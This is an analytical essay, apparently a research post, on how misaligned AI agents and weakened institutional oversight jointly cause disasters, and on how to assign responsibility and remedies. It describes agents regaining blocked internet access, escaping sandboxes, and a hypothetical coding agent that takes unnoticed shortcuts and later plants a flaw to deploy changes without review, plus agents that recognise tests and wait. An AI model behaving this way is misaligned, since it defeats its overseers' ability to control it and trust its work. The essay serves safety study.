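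The same problem arises in legal cases where two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, reach it together. The house would still have burned down if only one fire had reached it, so neither fire seems to be a cause when we ask what would have happened without it. Courts have often treated both as causes anyway. Likewise, the agent and the company's staff were both causes here, although preventing either failure alone would have changed nothing. Asking which single change would have prevented a disaster is a good way to look for a remedy, but it can miss real causes.

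### How much was due to the agent?

After a disaster that required both a misaligned agent and weakened institutions, people will want to know how much of it the agent caused. There may be no answer, for a reason the biologist Richard Lewontin gave when writing about genes and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), Lewontin imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each one laid. But if one only prepares mortar and the other only lays bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would not tell us how much of the wall each man built. In the same way, it makes no sense to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes.

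Assigning percentages of responsibility makes sense when causes act independently. If an agent caused 30 outages last year and staff caused ten others on their own, the agent was responsible for three quarters of the total. But if each of the 40 outages required both a bad change by the agent and a careless approval, they can't be divided between the two causes. The same is true of the extra unverified changes in Catalini and colleagues' formula, which appear only when alignment and verification decline together.

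Statisticians often measure something different, the share of variation across many cases that is associated with each cause. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies like the one in the table, 100 have misaligned agents, 900 have stopped inspecting changes, and the two failures are unrelated. Only the 90 companies with both failures suffer a disaster. A standard analysis of variance attributes about 89% of the variation in disasters to the agents, 1% to the institutions and 10% to the interaction between them.

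If 900 companies have misaligned agents and only 100 have stopped inspecting, there are again 90 disasters, and they happen in the same way. The analysis now attributes 89% to the institutions and 1% to the agents. The figures have swapped only because failure to inspect is now rarer than misalignment.

Such figures can mislead anyone choosing a remedy. In the first group, restoring inspections everywhere would prevent all 90 disasters, even though the analysis attributes just 1% of the variation to institutions. Lewontin made the same point about inherited diseases. Even if a trait is entirely heritable in one population, a simple change in the environment may alter it completely.

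Both causes are real even without a percentage for each, since removing either one would have prevented the disaster. Northcott, who extends Lewontin's criticism, believes a better measure of causal strength is possible. For most practical purposes, it is enough to ask how much a given repair would reduce the risk at a given company. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* recommends a similar comparison between changing people's incentives and other ways of reducing a risk.

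### Does talk of goals explain anything?

A sceptic might accept that the agent is a cause but see no need to say that it has goals. Knight Capital's losses, for example, could be explained without attributing goals to its code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated attributing goals as a practical way to predict behaviour. We can predict what something will do from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them. Dennett called the last approach the intentional stance. It works well for a chess computer, because a player who cannot trace its calculations can still expect it to protect its queen.

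The stance is most useful when circumstances change. This suggests testing whether a system finds another route to the same end when people close the first. Knight's code would have failed, since it would have stopped trading if its connection to the market had been cut. OpenAI's agents would have passed, since they soon got back online after staff closed their route through the software store. Anyone who assumed that the agents were trying to get online could have predicted this, whereas a list of their earlier actions would have been little help.

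We can also test what an agent is after by giving it what it seems to want. If an agent tries to escape from its sandbox to fetch a missing file for a spreadsheet, the developer can give it the file. An agent that only wanted to complete the spreadsheet should then stop trying to escape. If it keeps trying, it was probably after something else.

Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent whose behavior depends on both its goal and the institution overseeing it. The agent learns to pursue getting its changes deployed rather than writing good code. While reviewers watch closely, it mostly has to write efficient code, though it takes shortcuts they are unlikely to notice. Once its developers trust it, they give it more permissions and less oversight. It can then plant a flaw that lets it deploy later changes without any review. Its goal is the same, but it has more ways to pursue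 that goal now that oversight is weaker. Without reference to the goal, it would be hard to explain why the same agent did useful work early on and sabotage later.

One limit of the test is that things without goals can also find another route, as water does when it flows around a stone. But water cannot move uphill to reach a better channel, whereas OpenAI's agents put a lot of effort into a software store that was useful to them mainly as a means to something else. Taking such a roundabout route is better evidence of a goal than just getting past an obstacle.

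Critch's processes are a harder case. If a regulator stops one company from automating, its competitors may automate instead, and the economy ends up in the same place. Critch prefers not to call such a process an agent because he thinks the term would cause more confusion than it is worth. His example shows that we cannot tell from a workaround alone whether the agent or its surroundings were responsible. Researchers could find out by changing one at a time. If the agent still looks for workarounds at a different company, the tendency is probably its own. If the first company installs a different agent and its staff still find ways to avoid inspections, much of the problem lies with the company.

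A system that fails to find another route may still have a goal. It may lack the necessary skill, or it may recognise the test and wait. Passing the test also does not show that a goal will last or that the system is conscious.

Even with these limits, the test helps in choosing a remedy. For code like Knight's, fixing the fault and its trigger may be enough. If an agent keeps finding new routes, the company has to change what the agent pursues or close every route it could plausibly find. If competition keeps producing the same result, replacing one agent or one manager will not help for long, so a remedy has to cover the competitors too.

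### Who is responsible?

Latour concludes that responsibility for an action must be shared among all the people and things involved. This describes causes reasonably well but is less helpful after a disaster, because an AI agent cannot pay compensation, and blaming it may let its developer escape responsibility. Blaming the system can have the same effect. Rohin Shah, the lead author of DeepMind's paper, notes in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas the word "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

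The law draws finer distinctions than the one between agent and system. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five levels: intending a harm, knowing it will be a side effect, knowingly risking it, failing to recognise a risk one should have recognised, and causing harm one could not have been expected to foresee. These levels suit hybrid pathways because they depend on what people knew or should have known, not on how much they contributed to the harm.

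Suppose a company plants flaws in its agents' work and finds that reviewers miss 70% of them. If it changes nothing, it is reckless, because it knows the risk. A company that never tested its reviewers, although it easily could have, may be negligent. If a company tested its reviewers thoroughly and an agent still caused harm that nobody could have foreseen, the harm may be an accident. The agent could be equally misaligned in all three cases, but the company's responsibility would be very different.

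Responsibility is harder to settle when the two failures occur in different organisations. Suppose a developer sells a misaligned agent to a hospital that has stopped checking prescriptions. Each can truthfully say that no patient would have died if the other had done its job. This excuses neither, because each could have prevented the deaths. A court can still divide the compensation between them, but it has to consider how badly each behaved, because neither caused a separate part of the harm.

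Pressure from above does not remove individual responsibility either. One reader of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, arguing that the engineers had put looking good ahead of safety, even if they felt their jobs depended on it. But punishing those engineers would not have protected the next team from the same pressure. Whoever created that pressure also made a choice, and is often better able to change it.

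### Where should the effort go?

The agent account, taken alone, is a reason to spend on better training and testing of models, while the sociotechnical account is a reason for better staffing, stronger rules and less competitive pressure. Critch considers changes to agents and changes to the competition between them "valuable, complementary, and arguably necessary". How necessary it is to make both changes depends on whether a disaster requires both failures or only one.

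Suppose both failures are present. A project to realign the agent has a 90% chance of success, and a separate project to restore inspections has a 70% chance.

| What the company does | Chance of disaster if it takes both failures | Chance of disaster if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Realigns the agent only | 10% | 100% |
| Restores inspections only | 30% | 100% |
| Attempts both | 3% | 37% |

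If a disaster requires both a misaligned agent and a weakened institution, fixing either one can prevent it, and fixing the other provides a backup. If either failure is enough, fixing only one leaves the other able to cause the disaster. A company will rarely know which case it faces, and both may apply to the same agent, which might need careless reviewers to cause one kind of harm but not another. The company therefore has good reason to spend something on both.

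It still makes sense to divide the work between specialists. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an Australian government report, has separate sections on failures in how agents interact and failures in governance. But someone also has to watch how each repair affects the other. Realigning the agent could weaken inspections over time, because reviewers who rarely see mistakes get worse at spotting them. Better inspections are more likely to help alignment, because a developer that trains its agents on approvals will reward fewer fakes.

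This favours repairing oversight early, while reviewers can still understand and correct what agents do. Repairing oversight helps less as agents become more capable. Even excellent inspections offer little protection against an agent that can get past expert reviewers, so its developers would have to align it before giving it the chance to do serious harm.
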